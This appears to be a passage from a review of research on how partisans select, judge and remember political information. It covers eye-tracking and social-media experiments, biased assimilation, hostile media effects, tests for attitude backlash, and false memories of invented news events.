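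Sülflow, Winter and Schäfer (2018), in *Selective attention in the news feed*, studied a much more heated subject, Germany's refugee policy. They showed 103 people in Germany an imitation Facebook feed with posts for or against the policy, and varied whether a post agreed with the reader, how credible its source was and what another user had written underneath. Agreement had no effect on how long people looked at a post, but they preferred to select posts that supported their views. They spent more time on posts from credible sources and selected them more often. They also read for longer when the comment contradicted the post, perhaps because disagreement is interesting or takes more effort to follow.

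Tian and colleagues criticise how this experiment measured selection. Participants couldn't click on posts in the feed, so they said afterwards which ones they would have wanted to open. What people say they would do may be more consistent than what they actually do. The eye-tracking result doesn't have this problem, and it matches what the Chinese students did while skimming.

### Reading on and pressing "like"

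*Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement* (Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan, 2026) is the largest comparison of attention with other behaviour. The researchers built a copy of a social media site and used it to run one study in the United Kingdom and three in the United States. Of the 4,472 people who enrolled, about 3,300 clicked on something.

British participants saw 100 posts by parliamentary candidates, and Americans saw 120 posts by senators. Half leaned left and half leaned right, based on how a language model and the three researchers had labelled the first 100 characters of each post. Participants saw only those characters until they pressed "Read more". Everyone in each study had the same posts in a different random order, with random numbers of likes and shares beneath them. They had two minutes to scroll, read on, like or share as they wished, and later placed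 themselves on a left-right scale.

Barrie and colleagues then used odds ratios to measure how strongly a person's politics predicted each kind of click. The odds of an action are the chance that a person does it divided by the chance that she doesn't. A ratio of 1 would mean that politics made no difference. A ratio of 2 would mean that the odds of acting on a right-leaning post, compared with a left-leaning one, are twice as high for people one standard deviation further to the right.

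| Odds ratio | Read more | Like | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.08 | 1.76 | 1.82 |
| United States, representative sample | about 1.2 | 3.13 | 3.60 |
| All four studies combined | 1.08 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Suppose people with average politics treat left-leaning and right-leaning posts alike, and someone one standard deviation to their right opens 10 per cent of the left-leaning posts. She would open between 10 and 11 per cent of the right-leaning ones, according to the combined figures. If she liked 10 per cent of the left-leaning posts, she would like about 17 per cent of the right-leaning ones.

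Before collecting their data, the researchers predicted no link between politics and reading on, but they don't claim to have shown this. The estimate was slightly negative in one American study and largest in the representative sample, so a modest link is quite possible. But in all four studies politics predicted likes and shares more strongly than it predicted reading, and the result held in simulations where up to about 40 per cent of the posts were mislabelled.

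Some of the difference arises because a "like" usually shows other people that you approve, so it would be odd to give one to a senator you disagree with. The contrast is still useful because many studies of echo chambers rely on likes and shares, which would have made people's reading here look much more one-sided than it was.

The low figure for reading is also uncertain. Two minutes for 100 or 120 posts allows about a second each, so many participants can't have seen them all. The random order should have spread the missed posts evenly between the sides, but people scrolling that fast may often not have noticed which side a post was on. Barrie and colleagues accept that people might avoid opposing posts more on real sites if political cues, such as familiar names and pictures, are plainer there. A "Read more" button may also attract most clicks on posts whose opening lines are unclear,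 where people have the fewest political cues to act on.

### Brain activity while reading

To reduce the ambiguity of gaze data, Krämer and colleagues also recorded brain activity with EEG. German participants spent eight minutes searching a collection of about 86,000 news articles for information on immigration. Afterwards they rated how far they agreed with each of the sentences they had looked at longest.

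The researchers focused on theta waves, slow rhythms of 5 to 8 cycles a second that earlier studies had linked to memory and to processing information that supports a decision. Theta activity over the parietal area, towards the back of the head, was 0.72 standard deviations stronger for sentences that people agreed with than for sentences they disagreed with.

That figure comes from five people. Krämer and colleagues recruited eight but lost three to unusable or missing recordings. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.32 to 1.73, so the data are compatible with no difference or a small one in the other direction. They estimate a 0.89 probability that the difference is positive. They also report a ratio of 7.8 and describe it as how much better the data fit a difference than no difference. It appears to be only the odds that the difference is positive rather than negative, since 0.89 divided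 by 0.11 is about 8.

Even a firmer result wouldn't show that participants had paid less attention to the other side. They had already chosen and read these sentences, so a stronger response to the ones they agreed with would be a difference in processing. They agreed with 33 of the sentences and disagreed with 19, but this doesn't establish a lean in attention, because nobody counted how many sentences in the articles they would have agreed with.

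### What seems to bring the bias out

Across these studies, people's preference for content they agree with grows as the action becomes more deliberate. In the German Facebook experiment, agreement affected what people said they would open but not how long they looked. Google users opened a more partisan selection of links than they saw, and visitors to the imitation social media site liked posts much more selectively than they read them. One reason to expect this is that people have to look at a headline to find out whether they agree with it, so their first glances can't be very selective unless something reveals the content in advance.

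Clear political cues could lead people to look more at content from their own side. Tian and colleagues, who found no lean in skimming, had replaced every source with "Anonymous User" and every profile picture with a landscape painting. They also describe a 2020 experiment by Desirée Schmuck and others on political advertising, where the side is obvious at once. Highly involved people looked more at advertisements that matched their ideology and avoided posters from parties they opposed. Cues don't always have this effect. Gasparyan and Sirotkina, who tracked the eyes of a large and politically varied American sample, report that Democrats and Republicans tended to focus on the same objects in political images, although Democrats spent longer looking overall.

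Involvement in a subject probably also makes people favour congenial material, but the evidence is mixed. The studies of self-driving cars and everyday Chinese disputes found no such preference, while the Swedish study of people with firm political views found one. But refugee policy was about as divisive as any subject in Germany at the time, and people's gaze didn't favour congenial material there. People may also attend to a subject because they care about it, without favouring one side's arguments. *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* reports that among 1,451 Americans making choices that affected carbon emissions, Democrats spent relatively more time than Republicans on the carbon information (p < 0.001). The two groups trusted the emission certificates used in the task almost equally, so distrust of the certificates doesn't explain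 the difference. But information about how much carbon a choice would produce isn't an argument for either party, and people could skip it out of indifference as easily as to avoid unwelcome news.

The task can even reverse people's tendency to look more at content they agree with. Tian and colleagues describe an experiment by Jason Coronel and others in which Americans had 30 seconds to study a political story before passing it on from memory. They looked more at the parts that opposed their views, possibly because unfamiliar arguments take more effort to memorise. In other settings, too, a long look at an opposing argument may reflect effort that helps a person remember it.

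Trust in the source has the most consistent support. It affected both looking and choosing in the Swedish and German experiments. This fits with what Hart and colleagues found, that people no longer preferred articles they agreed with when the writers had no expertise. The German experiment varied credibility and agreement separately, and only credibility changed how long people looked. People in the Swedish study may therefore have looked longer at links from their own side partly because they trusted them more. Trust and agreement are hard to separate on a real results page. If Marta trusts the newspapers that favour a higher minimum wage and doubts the ones that oppose it, she can read mostly one side while believing that she is only avoiding bad journalism.

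## Selective perception: how people judge what they read

Joel read two articles from each side of the minimum wage debate to the end and came away more convinced of his opinion. Selective attention doesn't explain this, but how he judged the articles might. A reader can get the facts wrong, such as by thinking an article reported large job losses when it reported small ones. He can also get the facts right but find the evidence for his own side stronger, which is biased assimilation, or decide that the newspaper is hostile to his side. These can happen separately, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

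### Seeing different facts

In November 1951 Princeton beat Dartmouth in a very rough game of American football. Princeton's star player left with a broken nose, a Dartmouth player broke his leg, and each university's student newspaper blamed the other team. In *They Saw a Game* (1954), Hastorf and Cantril showed a film of the game to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students, who marked every foul they noticed.

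| Average number of infractions noticed | By the Dartmouth team | By the Princeton team |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

Princeton and Dartmouth students noticed almost the same number of infractions by Princeton, but Princeton students noticed more than twice as many by Dartmouth as Dartmouth students did. Princeton students called about two thirds of Dartmouth's infractions flagrant, while Dartmouth students called about half of the ones they noticed flagrant. A Dartmouth graduate who later watched the film could not find the fouls he had heard about, and sent a telegram asking for the part he thought was missing.

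The results don't require Hastorf and Cantril's radical conclusion that there was no single game "out there" for people to observe. The Princeton students watched the film about a month later than the Dartmouth students, so they had longer to hear the accusations. Deciding whether a tackle breaks the rules takes judgement as well as eyesight. A loyal student could also have noticed a foul and chosen not to mark it, although researchers have widely cited the study as evidence of unwitting distortion, as Boon and Davies (1996) point out in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall*. It's unclear which group was more biased. The referees penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, which is closer to what the Princeton students saw.

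*They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) used random assignment to avoid some of these problems. Participants acted as jurors in a case in which protesters were suing the police for breaking up a demonstration. Everyone watched the same video, but the researchers told half of them that the protesters were outside a clinic, opposing abortion. They told the other half that the protesters were outside a military recruitment centre, opposing the "don't ask, don't tell" policy, which barred openly gay people from serving. The Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, Kahan's own account of the study, explains that the footage came from a real demonstration involving the anti-gay Westboro Baptist Church. The researchers first checked with judges and lawyers that both stories were believable.

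Participants with egalitarian and individualist values would tend to support abortion rights and oppose the military policy. Seventy-six per cent of them thought the protesters had blocked pedestrians when the protest was supposedly about abortion, compared with 45 per cent when it was supposedly about the military. Among participants with hierarchical and communitarian values, who put more weight on traditional authority and duties to the community, the pattern was reversed, at 39 and 74 per cent.

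It is harder to say how far they saw different things. "Blocking" is a flexible word, and two people can agree that a pedestrian had to walk round a protester but disagree about whether the protester blocked her. Whether protesters screamed in people's faces is less open to interpretation, but participants disagreed about that too. Some people may also give the answer that suits their side without believing it. For example, committed supporters of Donald Trump have looked at photographs of his inauguration crowd and Barack Obama's and said Trump's was larger, though it was obviously smaller. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) cites a growing body of research that attributes at least part of partisans' apparent factual errors to such answers.

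### Judging the same evidence differently

In the best-known experiment on biased assimilation, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and selected 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, while the other compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted it. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so neither side always had the better study.

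The students first saw each study's result. They then read about its method and what critics had said about it, and rated it on a scale from −8 to 8.

| Average rating | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well conducted: study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
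| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Supporters rated the study they agreed with about three points higher than the other on both questions. Opponents preferred theirs by about two points, although they rated neither study highly.

This result has held up well. In 2014 Guess and Coppock gave 118 people online an updated version of the same materials. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that supported their view 3.2 points higher for quality and 4.1 points higher for persuasiveness than the study that opposed it. Among opponents, the gaps were 2.8 and 2.2 points.

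Researchers can make the test stricter by building both arguments from the same text. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment that included left-leaning and right-leaning arguments with inconsistent evidence. The two versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order and ended with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. Quality still affected the ratings, since the arguments that the researchers had designed to be good scored highest overall.

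In a meta-analysis, *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, Ditto and colleagues (2018) found partisan bias in both American liberals and conservatives. Some of the difference in ratings may be reasonable, because a person who already knows of good evidence on one side has grounds to be more sceptical of a study that contradicts it.

### Looking for flaws on one side

Lord and colleagues suggested that people accept evidence they agree with at face value and examine opposing evidence critically. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, turned this into a step-by-step model. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads that it should be abolished because courts may sentence innocent people to death. She automatically recalls related material, including her own opinion. If she agreed with the argument, she would then judge its strength without searching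 further. Because she disagrees, she deliberately searches her memory for something to undermine it, such as the number of appeals a prisoner can make. She then combines what she finds with any other considerations, some of which may be unbiased, and judges how strong the argument is.

Edwards and Smith's model predicts that people will have more thoughts about an opposing argument than about one they agree with, and spend more time on it, because only the opposing argument triggers the extra search. Two other explanations also predict biased ratings, but they predict about as many thoughts about one argument as about the other. People on each side might have different facts stored in memory, and so think mostly of points that favour their own view. Or, as the psychologist Ziva Kunda proposed, they might search their memories for support for their own conclusion whichever argument they read.

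To test this, they asked 112 students at the University of Michigan for their views on 45 statements and chose seven issues that divided them fairly evenly, including the death penalty and adoption by gay and lesbian couples. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students read 14 short arguments on a computer, one for each side of each issue, and rated how strong each argument was. The computer recorded how long they took. Afterwards the students listed the thoughts that came to mind about each conclusion.

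This experiment and a second one supported the model. Participants spent longer on opposing arguments, produced more extensive refutations of them and judged them weaker. The size and form of the bias depended on whether people felt strongly about the issue. The thought lists are weaker evidence than the reading times, because students wrote them after rating the arguments and may have thought of some objections only then. Edwards and Smith left open whether a wish to protect one's beliefs starts the search, since a person might look harder at an argument just because it is unexpected.

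*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found the same uneven treatment of political arguments. Participants argued against the ones they disagreed with and accepted the others uncritically. They also showed selective exposure, seeking out confirming arguments when they could choose whose to read. In a later experiment with eight political issues, people again argued against or discounted what they disagreed with. The extent depended on their political knowledge and the strength of their opinions.

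### Seeing balanced coverage as hostile

Partisans often complain that the news is against them. If people find support for their views in mixed evidence, we might expect them to think that balanced coverage supports them too. Vallone, Ross and Lepper studied this in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), using coverage of the massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut in September 1982. Lebanese Christian militiamen had entered the camps after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, and the news reports dealt largely with how far Israel was responsible.

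The participants were 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. They all watched the same 36 minutes of American network news and then answered questions about it.

| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
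| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the coverage favoured the other, and Vallone and colleagues proposed two reasons. The first follows from biased assimilation. Someone who accepts the evidence for her side and finds fault with the rest will believe that most of the good evidence supports her, so a report that gives both sides equal weight will seem unfair. The second is that the two groups perceived or remembered the content differently, as their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references suggest.

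The two sides seem to have differed both in what they thought the programmes contained and in how they judged fairness. They still disagreed about how fair the programmes were when the researchers statistically controlled for perceived content. But the students answered the questions after the broadcast, so the researchers couldn't separate what they noticed from what they remembered. Viewers may have paid more attention to attacks on their own side, or remembered them better because the attacks annoyed them.

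The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group, but this doesn't show that the pro-Israeli students were right, because neutral students who said they knew a lot about the conflict gave ratings of bias about midway between the two sides. Partisans who said they knew more saw more hostile bias. The correlation was 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students, counting bias in Israel's favour as hostile to the pro-Arab side. Self-rated knowledge was closely related to emotional involvement (r = 0.74), but it was the better predictor of perceived bias, which fits the idea that informed partisans notice more of what a programme left out.

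People don't always think the media are hostile. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66 per cent said coverage had generally been fair. Of those who saw a bias, 89 per cent thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular newspaper and magazine articles, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants still had strong feelings about the candidates, so the researchers chose a more heated subject for their main study.

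That choice seems to have worked, but *Oneness and Climate Reasoning Bias* (2026) notes that past research has linked biased reasoning only inconsistently to ego-involvement, meaning how closely an issue is tied to a person's sense of self. Still, scores of later studies have found hostile media effects in many other settings. Similarly, participants in the chatbot experiment by Sharma and colleagues noticed when the model was biased against them but not when it was biased in their favour. A search engine that gives equal space to both sides of the minimum wage debate could therefore seem slanted to both Marta and Joel.

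### Do biased judgements make opinions more extreme?

Lord and colleagues also concluded that reading mixed evidence had polarized their students. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents 1.7 points further against. This finding is the main source of the idea that balanced information makes people more extreme.

When they had seen only a study's results, both the students who supported the death penalty and those who opposed it reported moving in the direction of the evidence. The study that found deterrence moved supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points in favour, and the study that found no deterrence moved them 0.7 and 0.9 points against. But after reading about the methods and criticisms, supporters said that the study finding no deterrence had left them 0.7 points more in favour. The criticisms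 may have given them reasons to reject it. Guess and Coppock's replication only partly matches this, because its participants reported hardly any movement after seeing an opposing result on its own.

All these figures depend on people's own reports of how their views changed. Someone who has just written an essay about the flaws in an opposing study may feel more certain than before, even if she would have given the same answer a week earlier. Later researchers therefore measured attitudes before and after reading, as Arthur Miller and colleagues did in 1993. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured change this way has found attitude polarization. In Guess and Coppock's own replication, supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour of the death penalty and opponents 3.1 points against, but the before-and-after measure gave a different result.

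In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao distinguished two ways people's views change after they read mixed evidence. Some people move from a moderate view to an extreme one, which Kuhn and Lao consider genuine polarization. Others start out neutral and merely form a moderate opinion, although this would also increase the spread of opinion in a group. Kuhn and Lao found that genuine polarization occurs, but infrequently. They also suggest that simply thinking about the subject may be enough to produce such changes, in which case the evidence itself would not be responsible.

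To measure the effect of evidence, researchers need to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not. Lord and colleagues had no such comparison group. Without one, researchers can also easily miss polarization. If they select people with extreme views, some will usually give more moderate answers the second time just because their first answers were unusually extreme.

### Experiments with a comparison group

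Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to see different information in three large experiments. They were looking for backlash, where evidence for one side pushes people towards the other.

The first experiment surveyed 2,122 Americans in June 2016, when feelings about guns were strong after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, about ten days earlier. Some saw invented research showing that gun control worked, some saw research showing that it didn't, and the rest saw neither. The evidence had little effect on people's views about particular policies. But among people who had supported stricter gun laws, the evidence against gun control reduced support by about seven percentage points, moving this group towards the side they disagreed with.

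The second experiment was about the minimum wage, Marta and Joel's subject. Its 1,170 participants watched two videos on it and then said what the federal minimum, which was $7.25 an hour, should be. The figures below are differences from people who saw one video for each side, adjusted for earlier views and personal characteristics.

| Videos watched | Opponents of a rise | Moderates | Supporters |
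|---|---|---|---|
| Two in favour of a rise | +$0.60 | +$1.51 | +$1.40 |
| Two against | −$0.70 | −$0.93 | −$1.70 |
| Neutral videos | −$0.60 | −$0.46 | −$0.49 |

On average, every group moved in the direction of the videos they watched. Supporters moved at least as far in response to opposing videos as to videos from their own side. If they had dismissed the other side's arguments, one would expect the opposing videos to have moved them less.

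The third experiment, with 683 people, used the death penalty materials from 1979 but varied how much evidence each person saw for either side. Among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty, people who read two studies finding deterrence believed in it about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two studies finding the opposite. Attitudes to the death penalty itself differed less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.22 among opponents. It makes sense that attitudes would move less, since people can support or oppose the death penalty for reasons unrelated to deterrence.

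Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and the one exception was very small. Eleven were statistically significant at the usual level. Guess and Coppock calculate that such a pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, but their test treats the 24 estimates as independent, although many came from the same people answering related questions. The result is still strong evidence against widespread backlash. In the second and third experiments, the effects were smaller but still present at least ten days later.

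However, people can become more extreme without any backlash. If Joel moved one point for every article he agreed with and not at all for those he disagreed with, he would never move against the evidence, but a balanced set of articles would still make his opinion more extreme. A more direct test is to compare people who saw one item for each side with people who saw no persuasive material.

In Guess and Coppock's minimum wage experiment, people who watched one video for each side wanted a minimum wage about 50 to 60 cents higher than those who watched neutral videos (last row of the table). Supporters and opponents both moved up by similar amounts, whereas polarization would have moved supporters up and opponents down. The specific wages mentioned in the videos may have influenced the amounts people gave. When people were asked whether they favoured a rise, the differences were small and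 uncertain, and they did not run in opposite directions either.

The death penalty experiment had a similar result. Participants who read one study for each side believed in deterrence more than those who read two inconclusive studies, by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents. The comparison isn't perfect, because the experiment had no group that read nothing.

There was one possible sign of polarization. In the minimum wage experiment, opinions varied more among people who saw one pair of opposing videos than among those who saw the neutral ones. Some people may have moved away from the evidence, but opinions would also vary more if everyone moved in the same direction and some moved further than others.

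So people can rate evidence in a biased way and still be influenced by it. Someone who thinks an opposing study is weak may give it less weight than it deserves but still shift her opinion slightly. Coppock develops this view in his book *Persuasion in Parallel*, which reanalyses the minimum wage experiment along with other studies of persuasion.

### When people move away from the evidence

Several reports of backlash have not held up. An influential study found that white Americans supported the death penalty more when they learned that it disproportionately affects African Americans. Butler, Nyhan and colleagues could not reproduce this in the two studies in *Revisiting white backlash*, one of which used a nationally representative sample. Guess and Coppock describe a similar case in which corrections of false claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq appeared to backfire. Thomas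 Wood and Ethan Porter later ran 36 versions of that experiment on various topics and found a backfire effect in only one.

Other cases are harder to dismiss. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting false beliefs about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and Nyhan and Jason Reifler later replicated this. The outcome measured was what people intended to do, which isn't quite the same as a hardened false belief, because someone could accept the correction and then think of other reasons not to vaccinate.

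Taber and Lodge's study is the main evidence that biased judgement of arguments leads to attitude polarization. They found this polarization especially among people with the strongest opinions and the most political knowledge. Guess and Coppock looked for backlash among people with extreme views, strong party loyalties or a strong interest in the issue, and found none. But they didn't examine political knowledge, so their experiments don't fully test Taber and Lodge's result.

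Guess and Coppock also acknowledge that average effects can hide individuals who move the other way, and that people might react differently when arguing with an opponent than when reading a dry description of a study. Their participants could not choose what to read, whereas people searching online can leave an opposing article as soon as they recognise it. Still, polarization after reading balanced evidence seems uncommon. If Joel's opinion really hardened after he read two articles from each side, he would be one of the infrequent cases that Kuhn and Lao describe.

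## Selective retention: what people remember

A week after her search, Marta could quote a figure from her favourite article but only vaguely remembered that an economist disagreed. She had read just one paragraph of the only opposing article she opened, so what looks like selective retention may reflect how little she had to remember.

Memory can seem to favour one side for several reasons. Marta may have stored less of the opposing article in the first place (a difference in *encoding*) or lost it faster afterwards (a difference in *forgetting*). She may also remember fragments and fill the gaps with what she expects an economist to say, which psychologists call *reconstruction*. Or, if a researcher asks whether the article mentioned small businesses and she doesn't remember, she may guess whichever answer suits her view. This is a *response bias*, which affects her answers without changing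 what she remembers.

Researchers need to test people soon after reading and again later to separate encoding from forgetting. Whether they can also distinguish memory from guessing depends on the kind of test.

### Recall, recognition and guessing

In a recall test, people write down what they remember from a text, and someone has to score the answers for accuracy. In a recognition test, people see statements from the text mixed with new ones and say which they have seen before. Recognition tests are easier to score, but people can get many answers right by guessing.

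Suppose Marta remembers 60 per cent of the statements she read on each side. When she doesn't remember a statement, she still says she saw it half the time if she agrees with it and a fifth of the time if she disagrees.

| | Congenial statements | Opposing statements |
|---|---|---|
| Old statements she truly remembers | 60% | 60% |
| Old statements she says she saw (hits) | 80% | 68% |
| New statements she says she saw (false alarms) | 50% | 20% |

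A researcher who counted only hits would conclude that she remembers her own side better. The false alarms show how readily she guesses, and a standard correction removes the guesses:

share remembered = (hits − false alarms) / (1 − false alarms)

This gives (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 for the congenial statements and (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.60 for the opposing ones, so her memory is equally good for both.

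The formula assumes that people either remember a statement or guess blindly. In signal detection theory, every statement feels more or less familiar, and people say "yes" when the feeling passes some threshold. The theory measures memory by d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. On Marta's figures, d′ is 0.84 for congenial statements and 1.31 for opposing ones, which would mean she remembers opposing statements better. So researchers have to correct for guessing, but their choice of correction can affect the result.

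Merely belonging to a side can change how readily people accept information. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes a 2026 experiment that randomly assigned people to teams and asked them to judge whether information was true. They accepted information more readily when it favoured their team, although the teams did not differ in what they knew. The experiment tested judgements of truth, not memory, but people who can't remember whether they read a statement may well decide based on whether it sounds true.

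### Forty years of learning experiments

In 1943, Jerome Levine and Gardner Murphy asked supporters and opponents of communism to study texts for and against it. Each group learned the texts it agreed with faster and forgot them more slowly. For decades this was the best-known evidence that people better remember information that supports their views.

Greenwald and Sakumura (1967), in *Attitude and Selective Learning*, pointed out two problems with Levine and Murphy's study. Supporters of communism had probably met more pro-communist arguments before, so familiarity may have made those texts easier for them to learn. Levine and Murphy had also picked participants by their reputation as supporters or opponents and made no attempt to hide the study's purpose, so participants could have worked out what the researchers expected.

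Greenwald and Sakumura tried to find the same effect with statements for and against American involvement in Vietnam. In their first two experiments, 76 students heard 30 statements twice, rating how familiar each one was and then how much they agreed with it. They then took an unexpected recall test. For each statement, the researchers calculated the correlation between how much students agreed with it and how well they remembered it. The typical (median) correlation was 0.03 in the first experiment and −0.01 in the second, both practically zero.

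For the third experiment, Greenwald and Sakumura recruited 45 students with clear opinions on the war, told them this was why they had been chosen, and tested them four times on 12 statements. Supporters and opponents still didn't differ in which side's statements they learned better. Both groups remembered the anti-war statements better, even though they had rated them as less familiar and harder to remember. Greenwald and Sakumura suggest that people remember novel information more easily.

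Their results don't support the familiarity explanation either. Students tended to agree more with statements they found familiar, but they didn't remember the familiar ones any better.

The third experiment was also a rather weak test, because supporters and opponents of the war barely differed in how they rated the statements, and people who only mildly disagree with a statement have little reason to forget it. On a scale from −3 to +3, supporters gave the pro-war statements an average of 0.73 and the anti-war ones −0.14. Opponents gave them −0.03 and 0.41, respectively.

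Other experiments of the period had mixed results. As Greenwald and Sakumura recount, two studies on racial segregation in the 1950s confirmed the original finding but also found situations that reversed it. People remembered opposing arguments better when they expected to need them in a debate, much as Hart and colleagues found for choosing what to read. They also remembered opposing arguments better when the arguments were implausible, perhaps because people enjoy remembering the other side's silly arguments. In 1966 Patricia Waly and Stuart Cook tried three times to reproduce the basic effect with very similar materials and failed each time.

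In 1985, a meta-analysis by Julian Roberts combined four decades of this research and found that people remembered information that agreed with their views modestly better. A 1999 meta-analysis by Alice Eagly, Serena Chen, Shelly Chaiken and Kelly Shaw-Barnes found that this advantage was small on average, varied a great deal between studies and shrank as methods improved. Better methods would shrink the advantage if much of the early effect came from guessing that researchers had not corrected for, or from scorers who knew which side a participant was on.

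### Remembering an argument by arguing with it

Eagly's group then ran experiments to find out why the effect was so elusive. In *Why counterattitudinal messages are as memorable as proattitudinal messages* (Eagly and colleagues, 2000), they gave people messages about abortion or about gay people serving in the military. Participants disapproved of the messages they disagreed with but remembered them as well as those they agreed with.

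This held in all three experiments, whether people saw both sides or only one, whether the test used recall or recognition, and whether it came soon afterwards or two weeks later. Activists remembered both sides equally well, and so did non-activists. The result was also the same whether or not the researchers made people concentrate on the message.

Eagly and colleagues favour active defence as the explanation. People can protect their opinions by arguing back, as Edwards and Smith's students seem to have done, as well as by avoiding or forgetting unwelcome arguments, as earlier theories assumed. Arguing back requires people to understand the opposing claims, think about them for longer and connect them with what they already know, all of which helps them remember the claims. The participants' thoughts fitted this account, since thoughtful counterarguing seemed to improve their memory of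 opposing messages.

Active defence would also explain why Joel remembered both sides about equally well while becoming surer of his own. *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* (2001), a short review by Eagly and others, adds that people defend themselves this way only if they have enough motivation and mental capacity. Someone who is tired, bored or scrolling quickly may not bother, and so has no particular reason to remember the other side.

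The evidence that people remember congenial and opposing messages equally well is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it. We would also see equal memory if opinions had no effect on memory. And if the explanation is right, one might expect activists to remember opposing messages better than congenial ones, since they presumably have more motivation and more material for arguing back, but they didn't. Researchers could test the explanation better by stopping people from arguing back, for instance by distracting them, and checking whether they then remembered less of the opposing message.

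Some later work has found the older pattern. PsyPost's *Scientists reach a pessimistic conclusion after studying political bias in memory* reports a 2023 study by Franks, Otani and Roupe in which people remembered politically congenial material better. However, the study was online and used very simple material. If people found little to argue with, active defence would have had little chance to help.

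### Remembering events that never happened

People's memories look much more partisan when researchers ask about invented events. In 2010 the online magazine Slate surveyed its readers about recent political events. Each reader saw three real events and one of five invented ones, most of which were illustrated with a doctored photograph. *False memories of fabricated political events* (Frenda, Knowles and colleagues, 2013) analysed the answers of 5,269 people. Half said they remembered the invented event, and 27 per cent said they had seen it on the news.

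Liberals and conservatives differed in how likely they were to remember two of the five invented events. Liberals were more likely to remember President George W. Bush entertaining a baseball star at his ranch during Hurricane Katrina (odds ratio 3.2). Conservatives were more likely to remember seeing President Barack Obama shake hands with the president of Iran (odds ratio 1.9).

These results are shakier than the sample size suggests. Only 285 participants called themselves conservative, so each invented event had fewer than 60 conservative readers on average. The paper's two positive findings also rely on different measures: whether participants remembered that the Bush event happened, and whether they remembered *seeing* the Obama event. With five events and two possible measures, a couple of differences could arise by chance.

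In the week before Ireland's May 2018 referendum on legalising abortion, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues showed 3,140 people four true stories about the campaigns and two false ones (*False Memories for Fake News During Ireland's Abortion Referendum*, 2019). In one false story, a campaign had to destroy 25,000 posters because American lobbyists had illegally paid for them. Some participants read this about the Yes campaign, which supported legalisation, and others about the No campaign. In the other false story, a campaigner made an inflammatory remark about a real rape trial.

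| False story | Yes voters who remembered or believed it | No voters who remembered or believed it |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal posters, No campaign | 54% | 38% |
| Illegal posters, Yes campaign | 30% | 40% |
| Inflammatory remark, No campaign | 49% | 42% |
| Inflammatory remark, Yes campaign | 48% | 47% |

Each side was 10 to 16 percentage points more likely to remember or believe the poster scandal about its opponents. The remark produced no clear difference, possibly because some participants were thinking of the trial, which had really happened.

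The paper also states that people were 14 times more likely to remember the poster story if it suited their views, a figure best ignored. It is an odds ratio for someone who scored zero on a ten-question vocabulary test, and the average score was 7.6. For an average scorer, the same equation gives a much smaller ratio:

e^(2.66 − 0.22 × 7.6) ≈ 2.7

Even this figure is probably too high. About 86 per cent of the committed voters were on the Yes side, so for most of them the story that suited their views was the one about No posters. That version was more believable in general. Among people who weren't going to vote, 35 per cent remembered it, compared with 16 per cent for the Yes version.

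### Guesses or memories?

All of these partisan gaps are in false alarms, where participants report remembering something they never saw. A response bias would produce this pattern even in people who remember real arguments from both sides equally well. Slate's readers who remembered more of the true events were also more likely to remember the false one, which suggests a general readiness to say "yes". Frenda and colleagues suggest that political awareness may make people more susceptible to false memories, but some readers may have been reluctant to admit that they didn't remember.

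But guessing probably isn't the full explanation. Irish participants could say they didn't remember an event but believed it had happened, and the gap for the posters remained after Murphy and colleagues excluded everyone who chose that answer. Some people also added details. One No voter wrote that the posters shouldn't have been burned, although the story mentioned no fire. When the researchers warned participants that some stories might be fake and asked them to identify any they suspected, only 31 per cent of those who had "remembered" the poster story selected it.

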